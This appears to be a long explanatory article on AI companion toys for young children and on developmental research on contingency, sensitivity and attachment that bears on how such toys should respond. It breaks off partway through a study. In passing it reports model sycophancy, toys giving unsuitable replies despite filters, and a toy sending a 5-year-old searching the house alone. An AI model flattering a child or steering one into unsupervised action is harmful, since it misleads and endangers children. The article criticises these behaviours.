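# How AI companions should behave with young children: what research on contingency, mismatch and repair supports

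## AI companions for children under six and the question of how they should behave

An AI companion is a toy, robot or app that uses a language model to hold open-ended conversation and presents itself as a friend or playmate. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce fluent replies to whatever a person writes or says. Companions for young children are usually soft toys or small robots with a voice. Makers sell them for children as young as three, and developmental scientists have warned against them for children under three. The dispute is partly about privacy and unsafe content, and partly about what sort of conversational partner a small child should have.

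### How an AI companion works

An AI companion generates a new reply each time, whereas older talking dolls played back a fixed set of recorded phrases. A microphone picks up sound continuously, after a wake word or while the child holds a button, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. The device usually sends that text over the internet to a language model, along with instructions from the maker that the child never hears and often notes on earlier conversations. The model returns a written reply, a filter may check it for unsuitable content, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud.

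Most AI toys rely on the leading commercial models, according to the *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) from Fairplay, a US group that campaigns against marketing to children. The toy maker Curio already uses OpenAI's models, and Mattel has partnered with OpenAI for future toys. The toy maker adds the body, the voice, the filter and the hidden instructions.

AI companions for young children range from plush toys, such as Curio's Grem, to small robots with screens, such as Miko 3. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested both and a third toy, Bondu, for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It listed the features that make such a toy feel like a friend: it recalls previous conversations, uses the child's name often and expresses excitement or concern about what the child is doing. The toys also malfunctioned often. They struggled with background noise, needed repetition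 and lagged before answering. When a toy mishears a child, the error carries through to its reply, because the model responds to the text it receives.

Sales figures are rough. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, estimates that 22 million AI toys were sold worldwide in 2025, 10 million of them educational, but names no source, and the total may include toys that do not converse. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back*, a commentary from the US think tank, values AI toys at nearly $35 billion. That would be about $1,600 a toy, so the two figures must cover different things. Surveys of families are a little more reliable. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) reports a poll in which nearly half of parents had bought such a toy or considered it. Conversation with a chatbot is less common so far. The Hechinger Report, a US education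 newsroom, cites a survey in which 10 percent of children aged 5 to 8 had talked or texted with one.

### Why every companion has a character

A character specification is a written statement of how an AI system should behave, including its tone, what it claims to be, what it refuses and what it does in hard cases. For an AI companion, much of it goes into the hidden instructions, and some into the model's training or the filter's rules.

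The maker of an AI companion cannot avoid choosing how it behaves. Suppose a four-year-old tells the toy that her drawing is the best in the world, that two and two make five, or that she hates her brother. The same language model can reply with praise, a correction, a joke or a question, or the toy can stay silent. If the maker doesn't specify which, the toy falls back on the general-purpose model's defaults, which its developers shaped largely with adult users in mind. One of these defaults is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when that makes the reply less accurate or leaves out a useful correction.

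Even small design choices can need a policy. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, describe two children aged 5 and 6 playing with an AI soft toy whose battery ran down. The toy told the child to find a charger, and the 5-year-old began searching the house alone. The spoken prompt did not suggest fetching a grown-up. Shah and Murphy-Reuter recommend that makers include that suggestion, which takes one line in a specification. In other cases, two good aims conflict. In a small University of Cambridge study, a child told a toy that it was bedtime and the toy replied that it did not sleep, which was honest but spoiled the game.

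Designers can choose whether an AI toy acts as a friend. In Common Sense Media's polling, 70 percent of parents called help with learning extremely or very important in an AI toy. Only 22 percent wanted the toy to be a companion, and 56 percent said they did not. In *When AI Goes to the Nursery* (2026), Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, a Temple University psychologist who studies how children learn through play and language, argues for judging social companion products separately from products that complement learning. Her distinction is useful, but one device can do both jobs, and designers still have to decide how a toy sold as a tutor should speak.

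Specifying how an AI companion should behave does not guarantee that it will behave that way, because instructions influence a language model's replies without fully controlling them. All three toys that Common Sense Media tested gave unsuitable replies despite their guardrails. A maker still needs to decide what a good reply would be in order to judge whether a reply has failed.

### Serve and return, sensitivity and attachment

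Research on how adults respond to infants is the closest thing to a standard for how AI companions should behave with young children. Its basic unit is the back-and-forth exchange, which Harvard's Center on the Developing Child calls "serve and return". For example, a baby looks at a dog, and her father follows her gaze and says "Yes, a dog!" She babbles, and he waits for her to finish before answering. Each act depends on the one before it, and either partner can start. Developmental scientists think these exchanges play a large part in developing language, attention and emotional control.

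Caregivers differ in sensitivity, which is the ability to notice a child's signals, read them correctly and respond promptly and suitably. The term comes from the psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who spent many hours watching mothers and babies at home in the 1960s. Each part of sensitivity can fail separately. A parent may miss a signal while looking at his phone, notice the crying but mistake tiredness for hunger, or read the signal correctly but respond too late. Prompt replies are therefore not enough to make an AI companion sensitive, even though its most obvious strength is that it always replies.

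Ainsworth studied attachment to learn how sensitivity affected children. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, used "attachment" to mean a child's lasting tie to particular people, especially those the child turns to when frightened or hurt. A securely attached child uses a caregiver as a base for exploring and a source of comfort. Researchers usually assess attachment security between 12 and 24 months.

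Their best-known method is the strange situation procedure, which Ainsworth and her colleagues devised for one-year-olds. It runs through eight short episodes, most of them about three minutes long, in an unfamiliar room with toys:

1. A researcher shows the caregiver and child into the room.
2. The child explores while the caregiver sits by.
3. A stranger comes in, talks to the caregiver and then approaches the child.
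4. The caregiver leaves the child with the stranger.
5. The caregiver returns and the stranger goes.
6. The caregiver leaves again, and this time the child is alone.
7. The stranger comes back and offers comfort.
8. The caregiver returns.

Observers pay most attention to the two reunions. A securely attached child, whether or not they cried, greets the caregiver or seeks contact, settles and goes back to playing. A child with an avoidant pattern turns away from the caregiver or carries on as if nothing had happened. A child with a resistant pattern wants to be held but is also angry, and does not calm down. Later researchers added a disorganized category for children who freeze, or who approach and retreat with no clear strategy. The result describes the child's relationship with one caregiver, so the same child can be secure with one parent and avoidant with the other.

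Attachment in this sense is narrower than in most writing about toys. Common Sense Media warns of "attachment" when a child treats the toy as a real friend, prefers it to people or becomes distressed without it. Those signs may well deserve concern, but they do not establish that the child uses the toy as a base for exploring or that the child's attachment to a parent has changed.

### Birth to three, and three to six

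How an AI companion can help or harm a child depends on what the child can contribute to a conversation, which changes greatly between birth and the first year of school.

Newborns already know their mother's voice. Within two or three months babies smile back at people and take turns cooing, and by the middle of the first year they babble. Many say a first word around their first birthday and join two words together before their second. By three, most speak in short sentences that a stranger can mostly follow. For most of this period, a child converses by gaze, gesture, touch and crying, and the adult supplies nearly all the words. A toy that works from a microphone and a transcript detects very little of the child's communication, and it cannot lift the child up. In an opinion piece summarised in the University of Maryland's *We Don’t Let Babies Play With Electricity*, Rachel Romeo and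 Ellen Roche, developmental neuroscientists at the university, point out that caregivers pair their words with touch, eye contact and facial expression.

Between three and six, children start to hold real spoken conversations. They ask why, report what happened at nursery, invent stories and assign roles in games. They also mispronounce words, stop halfway and change the subject without warning, which makes speech recognition difficult. This problem is shrinking, and the World Economic Forum's *Our children risk learning to be human from a machine* (2026) predicts that software will soon cope with young children's halting, variable speech, allowing them to use companions without swiping or typing. Around four or five, most children come to understand that another person can hold a false belief, but their ideas about what a machine knows or feels may still be unclear. They are also spending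 more time with other children, who want the same toy and do not give way.

The main worry with a baby is that a device will take time or attention away from exchanges with people. A four-year-old might also learn from the device how a friend behaves. Published advice does not always separate the two age groups, and both Common Sense Media and the Canadian Paediatric Society advise against AI toys for preschoolers too.

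### The scientists' statement of September 2025

The best-known warning covers only AI use from birth to age three. In mid-September 2025, 19 authors released *Scientists issue urgent warning about AI and young children*, a short position statement addressed to the public. Roche and Hirsh-Pasek were joint first authors. The others included Romeo; Roberta Golinkoff, who studies how infants learn language; the psychologists Angela Duckworth and Philip Zelazo; and Dana Suskind, a University of Chicago surgeon who fits deaf children with cochlear implants and studies early language. They invited colleagues to sign it.

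Four of the 19, with Kris Perry of the research organisation Children and Screens, set out the reasoning that same week in *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact* (2025). They say that babies bond with people through touch, smell, gaze and voice together. An AI system can imitate some of this, and they suspect that a baby could not tell the difference. They argue that social development depends on the uneven, "just-right" timing of human exchanges, which they contrast with a machine's mechanical or perfect timing. They also describe babies as active partners who need regular encounters with difficult emotions, their own and other people's, to learn to manage them, whereas a chatbot is endlessly patient and backs down when someone is annoyed with it.

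These claims are not equally well supported. Young children's need for responsive care is about as well established as anything in developmental science. Roche and colleagues cite research on Romanian orphanages, which compared children who moved to foster families with children who stayed in institutions. That work shows what happens when human care is missing. A child with a talking bear and attentive parents is in a different position, so we can't infer from the orphanage findings how much the bear matters. The contrast in timing is also weaker than it looks, at least for current products, since Common Sense Media's testers complained of toys that lagged and missed what they said.

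Roche and colleagues write that nobody yet knows what "perfect partners" will do to people's brains or to their dealings with one another, and they say much the same about emotionally hollow exchanges with a machine. They argue for guardrails as a precaution, because the early years matter a great deal, the effects are unknown, and today's babies will have outgrown several sensitive periods before the first results are available. They do not oppose AI as such, and think adults could use it, for example, to spot developmental delays early.

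Direct evidence has remained scarce since then. Spichak reports that the Cambridge researchers found only seven earlier studies of AI toys and early development, all published between 2019 and 2022, before toys with large language models became common. At a webinar in April 2026, published as Brookings' *Raising Young Children in an AI World* (2026), Hirsh-Pasek distinguished three dangers. Disruption occurs when a parent's phone interrupts an exchange, and displacement occurs when a device takes up time or occasions the child would otherwise have with people. She regards both as well studied. The third, which she calls derailment, is the possibility that a child's social development goes off course because the child takes a machine for a social partner. She said "We don't really know the impact" of derailment, but she expects it to be bad.

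### Always answering and always agreeing

Critics often object that AI companions are too accommodating. Common Sense Media objects to the "always-available, always-agreeable" companion, Brookings to one that is "ever-compliant", and Suskind, in The Hechinger Report, to AI friends that are too "deferential". This complaint combines how reliably a companion responds to a child with how readily it agrees with her, and the two can vary independently. A companion might answer everything a child says and often disagree, or it might miss half of what she says and flatter her whenever it replies.

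There are arguments that an AI companion is good for a child under six, that it is harmless, and that it is bad. Prompt replies to what a child says are much of what researchers admire in a good caregiver, and a busy household may not provide many of them in the evening. Children have also loved stuffed animals and television characters for generations without obvious damage, even though stuffed animals never disagree with them. But Shah and Murphy-Reuter point out that the new toys, unlike stuffed animals, respond to what a particular child says, yet have no needs or feelings that the child must take into account.

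A maker who accepts the complaint still has to decide what the companion should do instead. It could deliberately ignore the child some of the time, contradict her, or act tired and hurt as a playmate would. None of these is plainly an improvement. Ignoring a crying two-year-old would be worse than answering her, and a toy's claim to have hurt feelings would be false. With so few studies of companions themselves, the best available guide is older research on how closely caregivers' responses follow what an infant does, how often the two are mismatched, and how they recover. Most of it concerns babies and their mothers, so it applies less directly to a five-year-old and a robot.

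## What contingency is and how infants detect it

Contingency is the degree to which one partner's response depends statistically on what the other has just done. If a father speaks after 60 percent of his daughter's babbles, he may be answering her, or he may talk so much that his speech often follows her babbling by chance. To find out which, a researcher also has to count how often he speaks when she has been quiet.

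### Measuring contingency

The usual measure is the difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(response given the child's act) − P(response given no act)

Psychologists write this difference as ΔP and use it for people of all ages. In *Impaired awareness of action-outcome contingency and causality during healthy ageing*, for example, contingency is positive when an action makes an outcome more likely, zero when it makes no difference and negative when it makes the outcome less likely. ΔP ranges from −1 to 1, and a toy that fell silent whenever the baby babbled would have a negative ΔP.

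Suppose a researcher films a father and baby for ten minutes and divides the film into 300 windows of two seconds. The baby babbles in 100 of them, and her father speaks after the babble in 60 of those. She is quiet in the other 200, and he speaks in 20 of those. The probability that he speaks is 60/100 = 0.6 when she babbles and 20/200 = 0.1 when she is quiet, so the contingency, the difference between the two, is 0.5.

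John S. Watson, a Berkeley psychologist (not the behaviourist John B. Watson), spent much of his career studying how babies discover that they control things. In *Contingency and its 2 indexes within conditional-probability analysis* (1997), he compared four ways of detecting a link between an act and an event: closeness in time, correlation, conditional probability and logical implication. He argued that conditional probability is statistically the most powerful, partly because it provides two indices. The sufficiency index, calculated forward in time from the act, is the share of acts that a response follows. The necessity index, calculated backward from the response, is the share of responses that an act preceded. If there are 100 acts and 80 responses, and 60 of those responses follow an act, the sufficiency index is 0.6 (60 of 100) and the necessity index is 0.75 (60 of 80).

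Watson and the Hungarian psychologist György Gergely give an everyday example in a 1996 paper, published in Hungarian as *A szülői érzelmi tükrözés szociális biofeedback modellje* (Gergely and Watson, 1998). Even the most devoted mother cannot pick up her baby every time he cries, which lowers the sufficiency index. She also sometimes picks him up when he has not cried, which lowers the necessity index.

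The table compares the father with three imaginary toys, assuming the same 100 windows with a babble and 200 without.

| Partner | Responses after a babble | Responses without a babble | Difference | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 60 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Toy that answers every babble and nothing else | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toy that speaks every eight seconds | 25 | 50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
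| Toy that never stops talking | 100 | 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The toy on a timer speaks 75 times, almost as often as the father, but nothing it does depends on the baby. The toy that talks constantly has a sufficiency index of 1 because it speaks after every babble. Its necessity index is 0.33 because a third of all windows contain a babble, so a third of its speech follows one by coincidence. Neither index means much unless it is compared with the value expected by chance.

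A parent listening from the next room could easily mistake a toy on a timer for a responsive one. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* reports experiments in which people consistently saw a positive relation between two events that were unrelated.

The result also depends on the length of the window. A toy that needed four seconds to process speech could answer every babble and still score close to zero in two-second windows. A longer window would include the late answers, along with more coincidences. Window length matters for AI toys because testers have complained that they lag. Delay also matters for babies, because a baby can detect a contingency only if she still has some trace of her own act when the response arrives. In a 2004 interview for the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD), Watson said the risky part of his theory was its assumption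 that babies keep track of what they did over a span of time.

### Frequency, imitation and warmth

A toy on a timer can respond often without being contingent, because it goes off regardless of what the infant does. Imitation and warmth are also easy to confuse with contingency, since attentive parents usually offer all of them at once.

Imitation concerns the form of a response. A mother who sticks out her tongue just after her baby does is both contingent and imitative. If she says "Hello, you!" instead, she is contingent without imitating, and if she copies him five minutes later, she is imitating with hardly any contingency. Warmth concerns the feeling in a response. A grandmother who sings lovingly to a baby absorbed in the ceiling fan is warm, but her singing doesn't depend on anything the baby does. A father who snapped at 60 of the 100 babbles would get the same score as one who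 smiled at them. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a partner, whether a parent or a toy, is sensitive in Ainsworth's sense.

### Contingency as a time-series measure

Counting windows works for separate events such as babbles. Facial expression, gaze and tone of voice change continuously, so researchers who film mothers and babies face to face often code each partner's state second by second and treat the codes as two time series. They then try to predict each partner's state from what came just before. In simplified form:

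mother now = *a* × mother a moment ago + *b* × baby a moment ago + everything else

The coefficient *a* is the mother's self-contingency, which is how strongly her previous behaviour predicts what she does next. It is high if her expression changes slowly and predictably. The coefficient *b* is her interactive contingency, which is how strongly the baby's most recent behaviour predicts what the mother does next. Swapping the roles gives the baby's two coefficients, so the method can show when a baby tracks her mother closely but the mother hardly tracks her.

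Researchers include self-contingency because people's moods tend to persist. If a mother and baby both tend to smile for twenty seconds at a time, their smiles will often overlap even when neither is paying attention to the other. Interactive contingency is how well one partner's behavior predicts the other's after accounting for each partner's self-contingency. It doesn't prove that one partner caused the other's change, since a noise in the corridor could change both their expressions.

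In these studies, researchers call a pair's contingency "high" when it exceeds that of other pairs in the sample. Interactive coefficients are usually far below 1, so a mother with high interactive contingency may still not respond to many of her baby's signals.

### Babies and mobiles

The best-known experiments on whether babies notice contingency began when Carolyn Rovee-Collier, a psychologist, wanted to keep her six-week-old son from crying while she studied for her exams. *Making the World Behave* (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021) recounts that she tied one end of her silk belt to his foot and the other to his mobile, so that the mobile moved when he did. He kicked more when the belt was attached and stopped when it wasn't.

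In the standard version, a baby lies in a crib with a ribbon around one ankle. For the first three minutes, the ribbon is tied to an empty stand while the researcher counts ordinary kicks. For the next nine minutes, it is tied to the mobile, which moves more the harder the baby kicks. The ribbon is then tied to the empty stand again for three minutes. Babies of two to three months doubled or tripled their rate of kicking within minutes of gaining control of the mobile. One reviewer dismissed the behaviour as "something a cockroach could learn", and another doubted the data because Jean Piaget, the Swiss developmental psychologist, had said that babies could not do this.

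The babies in Rovee-Collier's experiments moved the leg attached to the ribbon more than their other limbs. When she switched the ribbon to the other leg, they kicked more with that one and less with the first. Piaget had seen his own son shake toys above his crib at two months and attributed it to joy, but joy or general excitement should move all the limbs, so it does not explain such a specific change.

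Babies need little practice moving their limbs to detect contingency. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* (2026) tested three-month-olds in Tajikistan who had spent most of their lives with their limbs bound in a traditional cradle. They still learned that their kicks moved a mobile tethered to one leg, and they used that leg more. After the researchers disconnected the mobile, the babies kept kicking and showed frustration when nothing happened.

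However, the effect is less dependable in laboratories than in homes. In *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) replaced the mobile with stimulation on the babies' wrists that was clearly on or off, and six-month-olds detected the contingency within the first minute. A weak result may therefore reflect unclear feedback rather than a baby's inability to learn.

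Researchers still disagree about what babies understand when they kick for a reward. *Differing Views of Contingencies* (1997) explains that, for behaviour analysts, a contingency works largely by strengthening the act that came before the reward. Watson and others with a cognitive approach think the baby detects the relation between the act and the reward. A rising kick rate is not enough to show which view is right. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (2026) points out that a simulated agent with no model of cause and effect can produce one too.

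Some researchers find babies' behaviour just after the mobile is disconnected more informative. Babies often kick even harder before they give up, as if checking whether the mobile still works. In *Infants and Mobiles*, Xu and Triesch (2026) built a computer model that infers causes and tests those inferences when something unexpected happens. The model reproduced this burst of kicking, while rival models failed in some of the simulated conditions. Causal learning is therefore a plausible explanation, though the simulation doesn't prove that babies learn this way. On either account, babies change their behaviour when it starts to affect what happens around them.

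### Watson's "game"

In 1972, Watson described mobile experiments in which two-month-olds could turn a toy above the crib by moving their heads. According to the summary in *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds*, the babies moved their heads more once they had discovered the connection, and they also began to smile and coo at the toy. Babies in a yoked control group, who saw the same amount of movement but could not control it, did neither.

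Watson called this kind of exchange "the game". He proposed that people become important to babies because they play the game, which reverses the natural assumption that babies enjoy the game because people play it. A young baby can analyse what she controls, but she controls very little because she can't reliably grasp or push things. The clearest responses to her acts therefore come from the adults who look after her. A mechanism that treated clear contingency as a sign of a social partner would nearly always pick out people, though Watson's mobile would have triggered it by accident.

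One clinical case offers some support for the hypothesis. *Response-Contingent Stimulation as a Treatment for Developmental Failure in Infancy* describes a severely delayed eight-month-old who learned to work a mobile by kicking a pressure-sensitive pillow. At the same time, she began smiling at both the mobile and her mother for the first time. She remained severely delayed, and with one child and no comparison group, we cannot know how much the mobile contributed.

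The smiles may have a simpler explanation, which is that babies enjoy being in control. Gergely and Watson themselves write that the experience of control is pleasantly arousing. Smiling at a mobile would then be weak evidence that a baby takes it for a companion. Contingency also doesn't always indicate a social partner. A mirror and a piano both respond to what a person does, as Beier and Carey (2013) point out in *Contingency Is Not Enough*. Any mechanism of the kind Watson had in mind would have to distinguish a mother's responses from a reflection's.

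Watson nearly took a job applying these ideas to toys. He recalled in the SRCD interview that the toy company Creative Playthings made him the offer in 1967. He wanted to sell toys based on their proven effects on children's thinking, but the head of the company would let him study those effects only after the toys had gone on sale, so he went to Berkeley instead.

### Babies watching their own legs

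The mirror problem led to an experiment on whether babies can recognise perfect contingency. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, sat five-month-olds in front of two television screens for four minutes. One screen showed the baby's own legs live, and the other showed a recording of another baby's legs, filmed in the same seat. All the babies wore bright yellow booties, and the camera was upside down so that the legs on screen pointed the way a baby sees her own.

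The 20 babies in the first experiment spent 65 percent of their looking time on the other baby's legs. They might have told those legs from their own by glancing down and comparing, so in the second experiment a large bib hid their legs. A new group of 20 babies looked at the other baby's legs 66 percent of the time. These babies could not see their own legs directly, so they must have been matching what they felt in their muscles and joints to what they saw on screen, unless they recognised their own legs by their appearance.

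A third experiment addressed that possibility. Both screens now showed the baby's own legs in the same clothes, one live and the other recorded a few minutes earlier. The 20 babies looked at the recording 69 percent of the time, and 18 of them preferred it. Because the legs looked the same on both screens, the babies must have been responding to how each picture related to their movements. Later researchers have more often used a live picture with a short delay, which is a different test because a delayed picture still depends on what the baby did a moment ago.

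Bahrick and Watson then repeated the second experiment with 29 three-month-olds, expecting younger babies to prefer the live picture. On average they had no preference, looking at the other baby's legs 47 percent of the time. But only three babies looked at the other baby's legs 40 to 60 percent of the time. Fourteen looked at them less than that, and 12 looked at them more. Bahrick and Watson suggested that three-month-olds might be in transition, with some still absorbed in their own movements and others already more interested in someone else's.

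They also acknowledged a less interesting explanation. Each picture stayed on the same side for the whole four minutes, so a baby who got stuck looking left would have an extreme score whatever was on the left-hand screen. Some babies would favour one side and some the other, so the average would be near 50 percent, which is close to the actual result.

### The proposed switch at three months

Gergely and Watson built these findings into a broader theory, proposing that babies are born with a mechanism that calculates both of Watson's indices and works to make them equal. For example, a baby whose right leg is attached to a mobile might keep track of kicks with either leg. If she uses both legs equally, only half her kicks move the mobile, so sufficiency is 0.5. A kick precedes every movement of the mobile, so necessity is 1. This gap suggests that she is counting too many kinds of act. If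 she tracks only right-leg kicks, sufficiency rises to 1 as well. When sufficiency is higher than necessity, the better strategy is to try a wider range of acts.

According to the theory, the degree of contingency babies seek changes with age. For about the first three months, they seek perfect contingency, which in practice comes from their own bodies, because an arm moves exactly when the baby moves it. This helps them learn where their bodies end. From about three months, they come to prefer high but imperfect contingency, which an attentive parent provides, and this helps them discover other people.

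Evidence that babies make this calculation is limited. Watson found that babies responded most when both indices were fairly high and equal, and less when he raised only one, as the theory predicts. But he told the SRCD interviewer that there was "not a great deal of empirical support" for the idea that babies use both, though he still thought it worth pursuing. In *Probabilistic tools to gauge 6-month infants' ability to detect contingency*, a student tried his method on six-month-olds but could not get reliable results.

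The evidence for the switch is weaker than later summaries suggest. Gergely and Watson write that the three-month-olds in the 1985 study preferred the live picture, but on average they had no preference. The five-month-olds did prefer a recording to the perfectly contingent live picture, but the recording was not contingent at all. They may have found their own legs boring, as Bahrick and Watson suggested. To show that babies prefer high but imperfect contingency, an experimenter has to offer it alongside perfect contingency. Gergely and Watson rely on Watson's own later experiments for that result.

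Attempts to replicate infants' shift from preferring live video to preferring delayed video have had mixed results. In *Infants’ preference for delayed visual feedback revisited*, Zmyj gave six-month-olds a choice between live and delayed pictures of their legs. One group had no preference for the delayed picture. A second group preferred it on both testing occasions, but a baby's preference on one occasion did not predict her preference on the other. A preference that reflected each baby's stage of development should have been more stable. Earlier, in *No evidence for infants’ contingency detection as a precursor of toddlers’ self-recognition*, Klein-Radukic and Zmyj (2020) followed children from 6 to 26 months and found that contingency preference in infancy did not predict later self-recognition. One might expect it to if the early preference helps build a sense of self.

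Studies using touch seem to contradict the switch. *Self or (M)other?* (Maister, Hodossy and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which a brush strokes a baby while she watches a film of a brush stroking another baby or a doll. Day-old babies look longer at the other baby's face when the strokes on screen are perfectly in time with the strokes on their own face. Babies of 7 and 10 months also look longer at a doll's legs when the strokes are in time, although they are well past the age at which they should have stopped preferring perfect contingency. But the babies don't cause the strokes, so the experiments test whether what they feel matches what they see, which may call on a different ability from noticing the effects of their own actions.

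Maister and colleagues tested 21 babies of six to eight months and found that they preferred synchronised strokes when the face on screen was their mother's but not when it was a stranger's. The babies with the strongest preference were less well coordinated with their mothers in ordinary play. This suggests that attraction to perfect contingency may vary with a baby's relationships as well as with age, though the sample is small and the causation could run in either direction.

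*Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants* found that babies preferred the high contingency of an adult who imitated them to lower levels. This finding is harder to interpret because it could reflect a preference for near-perfect contingency or for contingency that is high but imperfect, since no adult copies a baby as exactly as a mirror does.

This ambiguity affects the whole proposal, which uses "perfect" in two senses. In the ribbon example, a mobile that moves after every kick and at no other time is perfectly contingent, since both indices are 1. In the 1985 paper, a mobile counts as imperfect because it swings in its own rhythm instead of copying the leg. A toy that answered every babble with a cheerful sentence and was otherwise silent would be perfect by the first standard and imperfect by the second. The theory therefore does not clearly predict whether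 a five-month-old would find such a toy dull or fascinating, and a designer could not use the theory to justify making the toy deliberately ignore a few babbles.

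## How much contingency is good for a child

Developmental scientists hold two views about how closely a caregiver's responses should follow what a baby does. One is that more contingency is better, because a baby who reliably gets a response learns that she can affect other people and count on them. The other is the midrange hypothesis, that moderate contingency between caregiver and infant is associated with better outcomes than very low or very high contingency. Both views predict that unresponsive care is bad for babies, but they differ on whether the most responsive care is best. An AI companion that never missed a turn would be an extreme case of responsive care.

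### Sensitive care and secure attachment

Most of the evidence for the first view concerns sensitivity. In *Sensitivity and Attachment*, Marianne De Wolff and Marinus van IJzendoorn (1997) pooled 21 studies, covering 1,099 children, that had rated mothers' sensitivity and assessed attachment in the strange situation. They found a correlation of 0.24 between the two. With a correlation that size, if half the mothers counted as sensitive and half the children were secure, about 62 percent of the sensitive mothers' children would be secure, against 38 percent of the others. In *Maternal and Paternal Sensitivity*, Sheri Madigan and colleagues (2024) pooled many more studies and found nearly the same correlation for mothers, about 0.25, and a slightly lower one for fathers.

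Experiments with parenting programmes suggest that parents' sensitivity contributes to children's attachment security, and that the correlation between the two is not fully explained by easygoing babies making their mothers look sensitive. *Less Is More* (Bakermans-Kranenburg, van IJzendoorn and Juffer, 2003) found that such programmes raised parents' sensitivity by about a third of a standard deviation and children's attachment security by about a fifth. Programmes that raised sensitivity more also tended to raise security more, as one would expect if sensitivity is a cause.

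Research on other outcomes has mostly had similar results. Grochowska and Kmita (2025), in *Exploring the Links between the Quality of Early Mother-Infant Interactions*, reviewed 30 studies in which researchers observed mothers and babies in the first eight months and then measured something about the child. The measures differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results, but most studies linked better interaction to better outcomes. In one, Ruth Feldman followed 31 pairs into adolescence and found that babies whose exchanges with their mothers were more synchronised later had higher verbal IQs and more capacity for empathy.

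None of this shows that more contingency is always better, because sensitivity involves more than contingency and a correlation measures only a linear trend. If children generally did better with more responsive mothers, but worse with the most responsive tenth, the correlation would still be positive. To test the midrange hypothesis, researchers have to measure contingency itself and examine its highest levels separately.

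### Vocal rhythm at four months

For *Rhythms of Dialogue in Infancy* (2001), Jaffe, Beebe and colleagues made 410 recordings of conversations involving 88 four-month-olds, some at home and some in a laboratory. Each baby "talked" with their mother and with a stranger, and the mother and the stranger also talked to each other. A computer tracked only sound and silence, in quarter-second steps. The researchers worked out how well each partner's pattern of sounds and pauses predicted the other's, which is a form of interactive contingency.

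The researchers assessed the babies at 12 months, measuring attachment with the strange situation and mental development with the Bayley Scales, a standard infant test. Babies whose vocal coordination had been in the middle of the range were most likely to be securely attached. Very tight coordination predicted resistant or disorganized attachment, and very loose coordination predicted avoidant attachment.

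Babies who had coordinated most tightly with the stranger in the laboratory scored highest on the Bayley scales, so the same behaviour that went with insecure attachment also went with better cognitive development. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that the meaning of high coordination depends on the partner, the place and the outcome.

Other early studies also found that secure babies came from the middle of the range, but their results differed on which babies were at the extremes. In a study by Malatesta and colleagues (1989), mothers whose facial expressions most often changed within a second of their baby's had babies who were later avoidant. In the vocal study, avoidant babies came from the loosely coordinated pairs. Both results could be true, since faces and voices may work differently. But then a pair could be too contingent in one channel and not contingent enough in another. Lewis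 and Feiring (1989) found that future avoidant babies received the most stimulation and future resistant babies the least, but this is partly a finding about quantity rather than contingency.

### Filming 84 mothers and babies

*The origins of 12-month attachment* (Beebe, Jaffe and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea from the vocal study to gaze, facial expression, touch and posture. The researchers recruited 152 mothers in a New York hospital within a day of the birth of a healthy first child. At four months, 132 of the pairs came to the laboratory, and 84 returned at 12 months for the strange situation. Most of the mothers who dropped out said they had gone back to work.

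At the four-month visit, the baby sat in an infant seat on a table, facing the mother. The researchers asked her to play as she would at home but without toys. One camera filmed each of them, and coders who did not know the baby's later attachment classification went through the first two and a half uninterrupted minutes second by second. They recorded, among other things:

- whether each partner was looking at the other's face
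- how positive or negative each partner's expression was, and how distressed the baby sounded
- how affectionate or rough the mother's touch was, and whether the baby was touching anything
- whether the mother sat upright, leaned forward or loomed into the baby's face, and whether the baby turned away

The researchers also combined gaze and expression into a single "engagement" score, which for babies included head position and voice as well. They then calculated both partners' self-contingency and interactive contingency in eight pairings, such as the baby's gaze with the mother's gaze, or the baby's engagement with the mother's touch. They used the previous three seconds to predict the next.

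Of the 84 babies, 47 were secure at 12 months, 16 resistant, 17 disorganized and 4 avoidant. Beebe and colleagues compared the secure babies with all 37 insecure babies, then with the resistant and disorganized groups separately. The avoidant group was too small to analyse separately, so the researchers could not test the earlier finding that loose coordination predicts avoidance.

### What the paper found

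Beebe and colleagues predicted that insecure attachment would go with unusually high contingency in some channels and unusually low contingency in others. They say their results partially supported this hypothesis. The table shows how many tests found a significant difference between an insecure group and the secure group, and in which direction.

| Measure at four months | All insecure babies | Resistant | Disorganized |
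|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's response to baby | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8, both lower |
| Baby's response to mother | 2 of 8, one higher and one lower | 3 of 8, one higher and two lower | 0 of 8 |
| Mother's self-contingency | 2 of 8, both lower | 1 of 8, lower | 3 of 8, one higher and two lower |
| Baby's self-contingency | 2 of 10, one higher and one lower | 1 of 10, lower | 4 of 10, two higher and two lower |

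The mother's response to her baby, the measure closest to what people mean by responsive care, produced the fewest differences. Mothers of insecure babies were not more contingent than mothers of secure babies in any comparison. The only two differences were in the disorganized group, whose mothers adjusted their engagement less to the baby's engagement and their touch less to the baby's touch. The engagement result was barely significant, but the touch result was much stronger. With 24 tests of the mother's response, about one would be significant by chance.

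The babies showed the unusually high interactive contingency. Those later classified as resistant followed their mothers' engagement more closely than those later classified as secure, with a coefficient of about 0.21 compared with 0.04. But they responded less to their mothers' touch, which tended to become rougher as the session went on. Beebe and colleagues describe these babies as watching their mothers' faces vigilantly while tuning out their mothers' touch.

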